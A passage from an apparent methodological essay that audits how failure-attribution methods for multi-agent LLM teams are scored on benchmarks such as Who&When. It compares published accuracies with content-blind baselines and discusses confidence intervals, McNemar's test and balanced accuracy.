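A baseline that is too low can make a useless method look passable. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o named the right agent in 12.64% of the Magentic-One test traces when it searched for the error by repeatedly halving the log. That looks like roughly chance if the baseline is 12.00%. But picking an agent at random with equal odds should score at least 17.5%, so GPT-4o seems to do worse than chance with this search method.

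### Choosing the rule without looking at the answers

The majority baseline is a fair description of a benchmark's own labels. It slightly overestimates what always guessing the most common label would score on new failures, because the label that is most common in a sample is partly so by luck.

The bias can matter in small benchmarks. Suppose four agents are each responsible for 25% of failures in the long run, and a benchmark has 58 traces. By chance, the most frequently responsible agent in those traces will account for about 32% of failures on average (own arithmetic). A rule that always names that agent will score 25% on average on the next 58 traces. This bias almost disappears when one agent causes clearly more failures than the others, but a similar one appears when someone tries a dozen content-blind rules on the test labels and reports the best score.

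The usual remedy in machine learning is to choose the rule on one set of traces and score it on another. A method and the rule it is compared with should also get the same information. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, for example, randomly split each subset into 30% unlabeled traces, 20% for choosing their method's settings and 50% for testing. They use the labels in the 20% to choose settings such as which layer of the language model to read, and break ties by agent-level accuracy. Anyone comparing their method with a content-blind rule could choose the rule on the same 20%.

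However, 20% of 58 traces is about 12. If WebSurfer causes 50% of failures and the Orchestrator 29%, WebSurfer will cause more failures than the Orchestrator in only about three-quarters of samples that small (own arithmetic). In most of the others, the rule would name the wrong agent and score about 20 points lower. More labeled traces of the same system would help, and TraceElephant has 91 for Magentic-One. One could choose the rule on those and test it on Who&When's 58, after checking that the two sets share no tasks and use the same agent names.

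Leave-one-out validation, which is appealing when there are so few traces, can badly underestimate the accuracy of a majority rule. It sets aside one trace, fits the rule on all the others, tests it on the one set aside, and repeats this for every trace. Suppose an invented benchmark has 100 failures, 50 by WebSurfer and 50 by the Orchestrator. When a WebSurfer failure is set aside, the remaining traces contain 49 WebSurfer failures and 50 Orchestrator failures, so the rule wrongly predicts the Orchestrator. When an Orchestrator failure is set aside, it wrongly predicts WebSurfer for the same reason. The rule therefore scores 0%, although always naming either agent would score 50%.

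A method scoring 40% would look impressive next to that zero. This problem arises only when the top agents are tied or one failure apart, but a benchmark designed to have balanced labels will meet that condition. To greatly reduce the problem, one can split the traces into random halves, fit the rule on one half and test it on the other. In the invented benchmark, the average over many splits is about 46% (own arithmetic). The average is a little below 50% because an agent that is over-represented in one half is under-represented in the other.

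### How much of a difference is luck?

Even a perfectly chosen baseline leaves the question of whether a method's lead over it would survive on new traces. For an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $N$ independent traces, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} .$$

With an accuracy of 55% on Who&When's 58 Magentic-One traces, the second term is 12.8 points (own arithmetic), so the method's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anything from 42% to 68%. WebSurfer is probably responsible for around half of the failures, so this range includes both the score from always blaming WebSurfer and clearly better scores.

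The interval shrinks slowly as traces are added. At the same accuracy, it is about 9 points either way for the 126 CaptainAgent traces and 7 points for all 184 traces. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 380 traces (own arithmetic). Setting traces aside for training or selection widens the interval. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues test on only 29 Magentic-One traces at a time, so each trace counts for 3.4 points and the interval is about 18 points either way (own arithmetic).

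Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this. Chen et al. and Wang et al. both average three independent runs, which smooths out the randomness in a language model's answers. But all three runs use the same traces, so if those traces happen to suit the method, the average will be too high. Nguyen-Thanh et al. instead average over three random splits, but each test set contains half of the traces, so the test sets must overlap.

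The standard deviation over such splits can therefore be much smaller than the real uncertainty. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o read whole Magentic-One traces and found the right step in 6.90% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.00, so it must have got 2 of 29 right in all three splits. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 29 runs from about 2% to 22% (own arithmetic). Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also use the Wilson formula for their error bars, and it works better than the simple formula for small samples or scores near 0 or 100%.

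The bootstrap can put an interval on the lift itself. It draws 58 traces at random, with replacement, from the 58 in the test set, computes the method's accuracy minus the rule's on that sample, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the rule was chosen on a separate set of traces, the bootstrap should resample that set too and choose the rule again each time, so that the interval reflects the risk of having picked the wrong rule. The two sets must stay separate, since otherwise copies of the same trace could be used both to choose the rule and to test it.

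A common shortcut is to compute one interval for the method and another for the rule and see whether they overlap. This wastes information, because both answered the same traces. A trace that both got right, or both got wrong, tells us nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the traces on which exactly one of them was right. Let $b$ be the number that only the method got right and $c$ the number that only the rule got right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these traces would be like a coin toss, so the exact two-sided p-value is

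$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

In a made-up comparison on 58 traces, a method gets 36 right and a program that always blames WebSurfer gets 30 right. If the method got all of the program's 30 right and 6 more, then $b=6$, $c=0$ and $p=0.03$. If it got 13 right that the program missed but missed 7 that the program got right, then $b=13$, $c=7$ and $p=0.26$. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers can't run the test if a paper publishes only accuracies. They need the method's answer for each trace.

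Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used this test to compare their voting protocol with a single language model acting as judge. With GPT-OSS 120B, the protocol attributed 53.7% of the 121 failures correctly and the judge 40.5% ($p=0.026$). That is 65 and 49 correct answers, and the p-value is possible only if the protocol alone was right on 31 traces and the judge alone on 15 (own arithmetic).

This is good evidence that voting beat the judge, but weaker evidence that it beat guessing, because the judge was not a strong baseline. The judge scored 30.6%, 36.4% and 40.5% with the three models in the study, against 35.9% for an equal-odds guess. Its scores were low partly because it could name several components or none, and either answer counted as wrong, whereas the voting protocol always had to name exactly one. A guesser that knows exactly one component is at fault has the same advantage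 as the protocol. A better test would replace the judge with the best content-blind rule and count the disagreements again.

Even this test would often miss a real lift on a small benchmark. If a method and a content-blind rule differ in correctness on 30% of traces, the method needs a true lift of about 20 points to have an 80% chance of reaching $p<0.05$ on 58 traces. Detecting a 5-point lift under the same conditions would take roughly 940 traces (own arithmetic), about five times as many as Who&When contains.

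## Do published methods beat a guess that reads nothing?

Some published methods probably beat such a guess, but the papers that report agent-level accuracy on Who&When don't include the comparison needed to show it. None of the papers in the table below reports the accuracy of always blaming WebSurfer.

Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in three ways. "All-at-once" gives the model the whole log and has it name an agent and a step. "Step-by-step" shows the log one step at a time and stops at the first step the model labels a mistake. "Binary search" has the model choose which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. They ran all three with and without giving the model the correct answer to the task, which a developer working from test questions would have.

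CHIEF, by Wang and colleagues, uses a model to turn the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and data dependencies. It then writes acceptance criteria for each subtask, works backwards through the subtasks that fail them, and tries to separate the original error from its later effects. SOAP is the two-stage method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues applied to the DVD run. Zheng and colleagues prompted a range of models directly, including some from 2026. All of these approaches are scored below on the Magentic-One traces.

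| Method | Model | Correct answer supplied | Traces | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All-at-once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Yes | 58 | 55.17% | 5.26% |
| All-at-once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No | 58 | 53.44% | 3.51% |
| CHIEF (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 58 | 77.59% | 29.31% |
| CHIEF (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 58 | 72.41% | 29.31% |
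| All-at-once (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No | 3 × 29 | 59.77% | 6.90% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 3 × 29 | 67.82% | 34.48% |
| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | Not stated | 28 | 60.71% | 7.14% |
| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 28 | 82.14% | 35.71% |

The rows don't form a ranking. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues average three overlapping test sets, and Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of theirs (by my arithmetic, 28 fits their scores). CHIEF's 77.59% is the best of six results, as Wang and colleagues tried six base models on the same traces. The other five scored between 63.79% and 70.68%.

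CHIEF did much worse when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran its released code. When not given the correct answer, it named the right agent in 48–54% of traces, compared with the 72.41% Wang and colleagues originally reported. The rerun used GPT-4o and two small open models, none of which Wang and colleagues had tried, so the weaker models may explain the whole difference.

### How large would WebSurfer's share have to be?

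The majority baseline always blames WebSurfer, so its accuracy equals WebSurfer's share of the failures. It matches all-at-once with the correct answer if WebSurfer is labeled as the agent at fault in 32 of the 58 traces, and it matches CHIEF if the count is 45 (own arithmetic). These papers do not give the exact count, but TraceElephant suggests about half, or 29.

If WebSurfer is at fault in 29 traces, all-at-once is ahead by three. A lead that small can't reach significance on McNemar's test, however the two sets of correct answers overlap. For a significant lead, WebSurfer would have to be at fault in 26 traces or fewer (45%), and all-at-once would have to get every one of those right (own arithmetic). Other runs of the same prompt don't look better. Across three papers and several models, all-at-once scores between 41% (OpenAI o1) and 60% on these traces, roughly what a program that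 always blames WebSurfer would score.

The evidence for CHIEF is much stronger. Suppose it got 45 traces right in a single run. If WebSurfer is at fault in 31 traces or fewer (53%), CHIEF's lead over always guessing WebSurfer is significant at the 5% level, regardless of which traces each gets right. Between 32 and 39, significance depends on that overlap, and at 40 or more the lead can't be significant (own arithmetic). So the original CHIEF result very likely reflects some real diagnosis, although picking the best of six models inflates it a little.

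The remaining scores come from too few traces to settle much. SOAP's 67.82% is about 20 of 29. Its lead over a program that got 14 of those right would be significant only if SOAP also got all 14. Opus 5 got 23 of 28. If WebSurfer caused 14 of these failures, the p-value for Opus 5's lead over always guessing WebSurfer could range from 0.004 to 0.06, depending on how many of those 14 Opus 5 also got right (own arithmetic).

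No single agent in the CaptainAgent traces is a good default guess, as WebSurfer is in the Magentic-One traces. Picking an agent at random gets 28–36%, depending on which agents count as candidates. GPT-4o with the all-at-once prompt scored 54.33% when given the task's correct answer and 51.12% without it. CHIEF scored 76.80% and 68.80% in the same two settings, SOAP scored 60.32%, and Opus 5 scored 66.67%. All four are well above random guessing, so the evidence that they have some skill is stronger here than on the Magentic-One traces. A better guessing rule that doesn't read the traces could weaken that evidence, but none has been tried yet.

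### What beating a random guess proves

Without the correct answer, Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step method scores 26.02% on the CaptainAgent traces, below their random baseline of 29.10%. This is an exception to their claim that all their methods outperform a random guess, from which they infer that the methods are "nontrivial" and that failure attribution needs language models. With the correct answer, step-by-step scores 35.20%, which brings its average across the two settings to 30.61% (own arithmetic), just above the baseline.

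The bigger problem is that beating the 12.00% baseline on the Magentic-One traces is no evidence that a method gains anything from reading them. A program that reads nothing and always blames WebSurfer would beat that baseline by nearly 40 points if WebSurfer causes half the failures. Step-by-step, at 33–34%, would probably score far below that program.

The same doubt applies to their explanation that all-at-once names agents better than step-by-step because it sees the whole log. Step-by-step stops at the first step it flags as an error, and in Magentic-One the Orchestrator speaks first and then between most other turns. An early false alarm will therefore often blame the Orchestrator, whereas a model that sees the whole log can blame the browser every time. Either cause, or both, could explain the ranking.

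Zhang and colleagues also tried using all-at-once to pick an agent, then step-by-step to look for the mistake among only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One traces, this raised step-level accuracy to 12.28%, from 4.39% for all-at-once and 7.90% for step-by-step. The natural control would be to skip the first stage and search only WebSurfer's steps in every trace, which would avoid reading the whole log. If that worked as well, the first stage would have been no more useful than always guessing WebSurfer.

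Zhang and colleagues also found that the methods work better in aggregate than on single traces. They counted how often each method blamed each agent on the Magentic-One traces and compared the counts with the labels. All three methods blamed WebSurfer most often, which matches the labels, and for two of the three the top two agents also matched. They suggest that developers could act on these totals even when the individual verdicts are unreliable.

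A judge can blame each agent for the correct number of failures and still get every verdict wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 100 failures, of which WebSurfer caused 50, the Orchestrator 30 and the Coder 20. A judge blames the Orchestrator for 30 of WebSurfer's failures and the Coder for the other 20, then blames WebSurfer for the 50 failures that the other two caused. Its totals for the three agents are 50, 30 and 20, the same as in the labels, but its accuracy is zero.

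A program that always blames WebSurfer also finds the most blamed agent. Somebody had to tell that program which agent to blame, whereas GPT-4o saw no labels, so its result may be somewhat useful to a developer who has none. But GPT-4o could have reached the same total from a general expectation that browsing goes wrong, or from the number of error messages that web pages produce. It might then keep blaming WebSurfer in a team whose real weakness was the Coder. This can't be ruled out with a single team in which WebSurfer really is the main culprit. Deliberately making the Coder worse, and checking whether GPT-4o then blames a different agent most often, would test it.

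### How much of the agent score comes from finding the step?

A method can name the right agent by finding the decisive step, or by missing the step and picking another turn by the same agent. When the predicted agent is always the one acting at the predicted step, agent-level accuracy $A$ and step-level accuracy $S$ obey

$$A = S + (1-S)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{A-S}{1-S},$$

where $c$ is the share of missed steps for which the method still names the right agent.

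SOAP names the agent that acted at the step it picks, so the formula is exact for it. On the Magentic-One traces, its agent accuracy of 67.82% and step accuracy of 34.48% give $c = 51\%$. The same paper reports 59.77% and 6.90% for GPT-4o with the all-at-once prompt, which give 57%. But GPT-4o names the agent separately, so it could have paired a correct step with the wrong agent. If it did so every time it picked the correct step, $c$ would be 64%, so the true figure lies between 57% and 64% (own arithmetic).

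At least 53 of GPT-4o's 59.77 points of agent-level accuracy therefore come from traces where it misses the step, compared with at least 33 of SOAP's 67.82. SOAP's eight-point lead comes entirely from traces where it finds the step, because when it misses the step, it names the right agent slightly less often than GPT-4o does.

Both values of $c$ are close to the result of blaming WebSurfer whenever the step is unclear. If WebSurfer caused half of the failures in which SOAP missed the step, a program that used SOAP's answer when SOAP found the right step and blamed WebSurfer otherwise would score 67.24% (own arithmetic), compared with SOAP's actual 67.82%. This doesn't show that SOAP guesses, but its agent score provides no evidence that it can identify the responsible agent better than this guess when it misses the step.

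A comparison with the CaptainAgent traces points the same way. There SOAP gets 60.32% of agents and 47.62% of steps right, so $c$ is only 24% (own arithmetic). SOAP is better at finding steps in these traces, and the teams are smaller, but its wrong steps land on the right agent half as often. The reason is largely mechanical. If the responsible agent takes $m$ of the $T$ turns in a trace, a wrong step picked at random belongs to that agent with probability

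$$\frac{m-1}{T-1}.$$

A CaptainAgent trace averages 8.7 turns and 3.6 agents. If the agents shared the turns equally, a method that picked a wrong step at random would still name the right agent about 18% of the time (own arithmetic). In a Magentic-One trace, WebSurfer may take a third or more of the turns, so when WebSurfer is the right agent, a method that misses the step has many other chances to name it.

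Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues interpret the GPT-4o result as a judge often blaming the right agent for the wrong reason. The accuracy figures don't establish this, because a wrong step can be a near miss or a later mistake of the same kind, and the judge's explanation might still be useful to a developer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, all-at-once scored 43.10% on these traces instead of about 4%. That higher score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random step could come that close in up to 46% of the traces (own arithmetic, from the random step-level accuracy of about 4.2%).

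The labeled step may not be the only defensible answer either. In one Who&When trace, the labeled error is WebSurfer's step 4, where it returned a page of search results without extracting anything from it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) argues that this was a reasonable intermediate step and did not prevent success. WebSurfer later kept clicking the same page and seeing the same view, even after the Orchestrator had refined its instructions. A judge that picked one of those clicks would be marked right on the agent but wrong on the step, though it may have found the more serious problem.

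In other traces, it is debatable which agent is at fault. *DoVer* (2025), which proposes debugging agent teams by intervening in failed runs, includes notes on several Who&When cases. In one, the labeled error is WebSurfer's failure at step 32 to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. At steps 53–55, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to pick a year in a calendar that could not be filtered by year. The notes mark both the agent and the step as ambiguous there. The run stopped at step 92, when a content filter caused an error.

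So a high $c$ can reflect a habit of blaming WebSurfer, a rough understanding of the run, or a questionable label. Each method's $c$ is also computed on a different set of traces, the ones where that method missed the step. If a method finds the step in many traces, the ones it misses are presumably harder. Small differences in $c$, such as 57% against 51%, are not worth interpreting.

Even when two methods differ widely in agent-level accuracy, choosing the higher scorer can mean rejecting the one that locates more errors. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, with the correct answer supplied, the method of Ge and colleagues that reruns each task 20 times finds the step in 41.38% of the Magentic-One traces, the best score on those traces, but the agent in only 62.07%, for a $c$ of 35%. CHIEF's accuracy is 12 points lower on steps and 16 points higher on agents, for a $c$ of 68% (own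 arithmetic).

CHIEF's components show a similar pattern, as giving the model only the graph, without the later stages, raised step-level accuracy from 5.17% to 18.96% but lowered agent-level accuracy from 50.00% to 37.93%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dense graph overloads the model. Another possibility is that the graph made the model less likely to blame the browser by default, which would lower agent-level accuracy on a benchmark where the browser is usually at fault. Counting how often the model named each agent with and without the graph would help distinguish these explanations.

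Among the models that Zheng and colleagues prompted, Opus 5 missed the step in 18 traces but still named the right agent in 13 of them, a $c$ of 72%. Gemma 3 4B has a $c$ of 58%. I calculated both values, and the formula is exact here because their agent score uses the agent at the predicted step. Opus 5's result may be a sign of partial understanding, but with 18 traces its long-run rate could be anything from about half to nearly nine-tenths.

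Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the decisive step from a model's internal activations. Probes on seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters found the right agent in 57–75% of the Magentic-One traces and the right step in 18–29%. They conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. That may well be true for the step, but the agent scores call for more caution. Most of the labeled steps in the training data are presumably by WebSurfer or the Orchestrator, so a probe can learn to pick steps that look like browsing without learning what a mistake looks like. Prompted models are not given these labels. A fair comparison would fit the content-blind rule to the same training traces.

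### An audit of step-level scores

Naagarajan and Streif have made the missing comparison for steps. They score three rules, one that always names the first step, one that always names the middle step and one that always names the last. They pick the best rule on a random half of the traces, score it on the other half, and average the scores over 2,000 such splits.

Naagarajan and Streif report a bootstrap interval and a paired permutation test for each method's lift over the best rule. For each trace, the test randomly either swaps the method's result with the rule's or leaves both in place. It repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If the method and the rule were equally good, swapping would make no difference on average, so a gap that few shuffled gaps match is evidence that the method is better. They test 30 method and data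 set pairs, and adjust the p-values so that no more than about 5% of the leads they accept should be flukes.

Always naming the last step worked well on the paper's simulated customer-service runs, in which most failed agents gave up. This rule was correct in 96% of retail failures and 88% of airline failures with an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent, and in 67% of airline failures with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's own method, which looks for unusual internal activations, was correct in 12%, 53% and 31%, respectively. A GPT-4o judge that read every step was also correct less often than this rule in all three cases.

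The judge's errors may come from a mismatch with the labeling convention rather than from bad reading. In the 32 longer airline runs of the larger agent, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps 18 times and the labeled step only six times. It picked early causes, while the labels mark the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller agent's airline failures and from 5% to 31% on the larger agent's, but it still didn't beat the last-step rule on either set.

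The rule's success came from the same convention. Naagarajan and Streif repeated the test on 38 failures for which a replay had confirmed a decisive step. On average, the labels were now before the middle of the run instead of at the end. The best rule scored 44%, compared with 42.5% for a random step, so the large advantage of using position had disappeared. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs last only a few steps. The 95% interval for the rule runs from 29% to 60%, so the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about any method.

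In the audit, two language-model judges beat the positional rules on all four subsets of ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which the task is to find the first wrong step. The rules do little better than chance there. On school-level problems, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step in 52% of cases, and the best rule in 19%. Six of the 30 pairs showed a significant lead after the correction, and all six were judges on ProcessBench. None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent traces showed a significant lead.

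A judge can still fail where positional rules are weak. On TRAIL, a set of 143 long agent traces with human annotations, the best rule got 10% of the steps right on one part and 3% on the other. GPT-4o never picked the exact labeled step, although it came within two steps in 18% of the traces.

### Published step-level results on Who&When

Naagarajan and Streif had only the published step-level accuracies for methods they could not run, so they could not use a paired test. Instead, they resampled the traces, found the best rule again in each sample, and simulated the method as independent draws at its reported accuracy. This makes the test less sensitive, but it accounts for the uncertainty in the baseline. Six of ten results passed this test.

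The table includes three methods that have not come up yet. In RAFFLES, a judge proposes an error and other models check it, over several rounds. AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained for failure attribution, and CORRECT looks up patterns from earlier errors.

| Method | Traces | Step accuracy | Lift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAFFLES | CaptainAgent | 51.6% | +35.7 | 25 to 46 |
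| AgenTracer, with correct answer | CaptainAgent | 42.9% | +27.0 | 16 to 37 |
| CORRECT | CaptainAgent | 38.1% | +22.2 | 12 to 33 |
| AgenTracer, without it | CaptainAgent | 37.3% | +21.4 | 11 to 32 |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues | CaptainAgent | 25.4% | +9.5 | −1 to 19 |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | +17.2 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | +15.5 | 2 to 29 |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 20.7% | +8.6 | −5 to 21 |
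| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2% | +5.1 | −7 to 17 |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to 7 |

For Magentic-One traces, the best result in the original Who&When paper is lower than the score from always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif also ran the benchmark's released all-at-once code with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model got 15.1% of the CaptainAgent steps right, while always naming the first step gets 15.9%.

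Naagarajan and Streif also expanded the original three rules to include blaming any fixed step number, again choosing the rule on one half of the traces and testing it on the other. For CaptainAgent, the best choice was to always blame the second step, which scored 26.0%, compared with 14.2% for the original three rules under the same procedure. This is about as good as the best method in the original paper.

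It also reduces the lift of a GPT-4o judge from 14 points to 4. Naagarajan and Streif ran this judge on these traces, and it found 30.2% of the steps. The scores in their results table show that the lift belongs to the judge, although their appendix attributes it to a simple text heuristic. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT remain far ahead on CaptainAgent.

The two successes on Magentic-One look less certain. The best fixed step scored 13.4% there, three points more than the original rules. The intervals for CHIEF and RAFFLES begin only two points above zero, so either method might fail against the larger family of rules. Naagarajan and Streif did not repeat the significance tests with that family.

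SOAP isn't in their table. By my calculation, its step-level accuracy is about 21 points higher than always guessing the best fixed step on both subsets, but it was measured on test sets half the size.

Naagarajan and Streif caution that a negative lift shows only that a method has not demonstrated skill on that benchmark. A method that reads the trace can still lose to a strong rule, as the judges did on the give-up failures. A positive lift shows that the method beat the positional rules in the comparison, but some other content-blind rule might do better, as guessing the second step did.

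### What the same audit would need for agents

Naagarajan and Streif report agent-level accuracy on Who&When for two methods, the text heuristic and their GPT-4o judge, without a baseline for comparison. The heuristic scores each step for error messages and retries, similarity to the previous step, and drift from the task, then attributes the failure to the agent at the highest-scoring step.

| Method | Magentic-One agent | Magentic-One step | CaptainAgent agent | CaptainAgent step |
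|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text heuristic | 65.5% | 17.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o judge | 50.0% | 17.2% | 42.9% | 30.2% |

On Magentic-One, the heuristic and the GPT-4o judge correctly identify the same number of steps, but the heuristic names the right agent in nine more traces (own arithmetic). The heuristic counts error messages and repetitions, which are probably common in WebSurfer's turns, so its lead likely comes from picking WebSurfer often rather than from analyzing the runs better than GPT-4o. On CaptainAgent, where picking WebSurfer often can't help, its score drops to 27.8%, about what a uniform random guess among the logged names would get.

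The heuristic is also similar to always naming the last step. On the Magentic-One traces, it identified the correct step in every trace where the last-step rule did, and in only three others. Always naming the agent who speaks last is therefore an obvious baseline for its 65.5% agent-level accuracy, as is always naming WebSurfer.

An agent-level audit can reuse most of the procedure, but besides step numbers it needs the sequence of agents in every trace and the labeled agent, both of which are in the released data. The auditor also has to merge the Orchestrator's different names in the logs. The audit should include separate rules for always blaming WebSurfer, the last speaker, the most active agent apart from the Orchestrator, and the agent at each fixed step.

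That last kind of rule may do surprisingly well on CaptainAgent. Blaming whoever acts at the second step would be right at least 26% of the time, because the second step is the correct step that often. If the rule also named the right agent in 18% of the other traces, as a random wrong step would, it would score about 39% (own arithmetic). This rough estimate is ten points above the random baseline that most papers quote, and above three of the six agent-level scores GPT-4o achieved on these traces in the original experiments.

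The audit would also need each method's answer for every trace, collected under the same conditions, with the correct answer either always supplied or always withheld. The published percentages allow only a less sensitive test, and having just 58 Magentic-One traces already limits sensitivity. CHIEF's answers would show whether the 45 traces it got right include failures by the Orchestrator, FileSurfer and the Assistant, which a program that always names WebSurfer gets wrong.

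## Which metrics separate diagnostic skill from base rates?

Agent-level accuracy counts correct answers regardless of which agent was at fault. A program that always blames WebSurfer is right only when WebSurfer caused the failure, so a metric that gives weight to the other agents' failures will expose it. Several standard metrics do this, but each has weaknesses.

Take again the invented benchmark of 100 failures, of which WebSurfer caused 60, the Orchestrator 25, the Coder 10 and FileSurfer 5. Method A always names WebSurfer. Method B, also invented, reads the traces and answers as follows. (A table like this is called a confusion matrix.)

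| Responsible agent | B names WebSurfer | B names Orchestrator | B names Coder | B names FileSurfer | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebSurfer | 36 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 60 |
| Orchestrator | 7 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| Coder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| FileSurfer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Times named | 46 | 31 | 13 | 10 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. A has higher accuracy, with 60 correct answers to B's 58. But B correctly attributes 22 of the 40 failures that WebSurfer did not cause, while A correctly attributes none of them.

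For the other metrics, let $K$ be the number of agents. As before, $p_k$ is agent $k$'s share of the failures and $q_k$ is its share of the method's answers. Recall, $R_k$, is the share of agent $k$'s failures that the method attributes to that agent. Precision, $P_k$, is the share of the method's "agent $k$" answers that are right. B's recall for FileSurfer is 3 out of 5, and its precision is 3 out of 10. Let $c = \sum_k p_k q_k$ be the expected accuracy if the answers were independent of the labels, and let $b$ be the majority baseline.

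| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | $\text{acc} = \sum_k p_k R_k$ | 60% | 58% |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k$ | 25% | 56.5% |
| Macro-F1 | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}$ | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | $\frac{\text{acc}-c}{1-c}$ | 0 | 0.33 |
| Matthews correlation | $\frac{\text{acc}-c}{\sqrt{(1-\sum_k q_k^2)(1-\sum_k p_k^2)}}$ | undefined, set to 0 | 0.34 |
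| Skill score | $\frac{\text{acc}-b}{1-b}$ | 0 | −0.05 |

Four of the six metrics put B far ahead. Accuracy and the skill score, which is accuracy on another scale, put A slightly ahead.

### How a method can have skill but no lift

Shuffling B's 100 answers at random among the traces would still leave about 37 right, because B often names WebSurfer and WebSurfer is often responsible. B gets 58 right, so its answers clearly carry information about which agent was at fault, but that information is too weak to outweigh the base rates.

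Suppose a method has found some evidence $e$ in a trace and is choosing between the Orchestrator and WebSurfer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{Orchestrator} \mid e)}{P(\text{WebSurfer} \mid e)} = \frac{25}{60} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{Orchestrator})}{P(e \mid \text{WebSurfer})}.$$

Naming the Orchestrator raises expected accuracy only if this ratio is above 1, so the evidence must favour the Orchestrator by more than $60/25 = 2.4$ to 1. The threshold is 6 to 1 for the Coder and 12 to 1 for FileSurfer.

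B's own answers can serve as the evidence. B outputs "Orchestrator" for 56% of the Orchestrator's failures and 23% of WebSurfer's, so this answer is 2.4 times as likely when the Orchestrator failed as when WebSurfer did, which is exactly the threshold.

| B's answer | Evidence for that agent over WebSurfer | Needed | That agent was responsible | WebSurfer was responsible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
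| Orchestrator | 2.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Coder | 5 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 5 | 6 |
| FileSurfer | 9 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 3 | 4 |

B is nine times as likely to name FileSurfer when FileSurfer is responsible as when WebSurfer is. But WebSurfer causes twelve times as many failures, so when B names FileSurfer, WebSurfer is still more likely to be responsible. Compared with always guessing WebSurfer, B gets the same number of traces right when it names the Orchestrator, one fewer when it names the Coder, and one fewer when it names FileSurfer, which accounts for its two-point deficit.

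Tuning for accuracy therefore suppresses predictions of rare agents. Suppose B's developers replaced each of its four answers with the name most often right when B gives that answer. They would replace "Coder" and "FileSurfer" with "WebSurfer", and could do the same with "Orchestrator", where "WebSurfer" is tied for most often right. B would then always answer "WebSurfer", as A does, which would raise its accuracy by two points but leave it unable to tell the agents apart.

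A positive lift over the majority baseline is evidence of skill, but a zero or negative lift does not show that a method ignored the trace. Method B, for example, reads every trace and has a lift of −2 points.

B's answers could still help a developer. WebSurfer is responsible for 78% of the failures B attributes to it and 44% of those B attributes to other agents. A developer with time to check two agents per failure could always check WebSurfer and the Orchestrator, which would cover 85 of the 100 failures. Checking WebSurfer and the other agent B names, or the Orchestrator if B names WebSurfer, would cover 89.

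### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives every agent the same weight, however many failures it caused. A guess that treats all traces alike names agent $k$ in a share $q_k$ of that agent's failures, as it does everywhere else, so its expected balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k q_k = \frac{1}{K}.$$

With four agents that is 25%, whether the guess always names WebSurfer, always names FileSurfer or picks at random.

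Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, compared common metrics on five properties and found that balanced accuracy, which the paper calls macro recall, has all five. Among other things, it never falls when a method gets one more case right, it has a known chance level, and it stays the same when only the label frequencies change. Opitz also explains the metric as a series of bets. For each trace, the method bets one coin on an agent, and a correct bet pays out at fair odds, so a correct "WebSurfer" returns $100/60 = 1.67$ coins and a correct "FileSurfer" returns 20. After 100 bets, A has broken even and B has won 126 coins.

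Balanced accuracy's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the few traces from rare agents. One more correct FileSurfer verdict raises B's balanced accuracy by 5 points, while one more correct WebSurfer verdict raises it by 0.4. B found three of FileSurfer's five failures, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 88% for its recall on that agent. FileSurfer accounts for 5% of the traces but over half of the variance in B's balanced accuracy. The interval for B's balanced accuracy is about 14 points either way, compared with 10 for plain accuracy.

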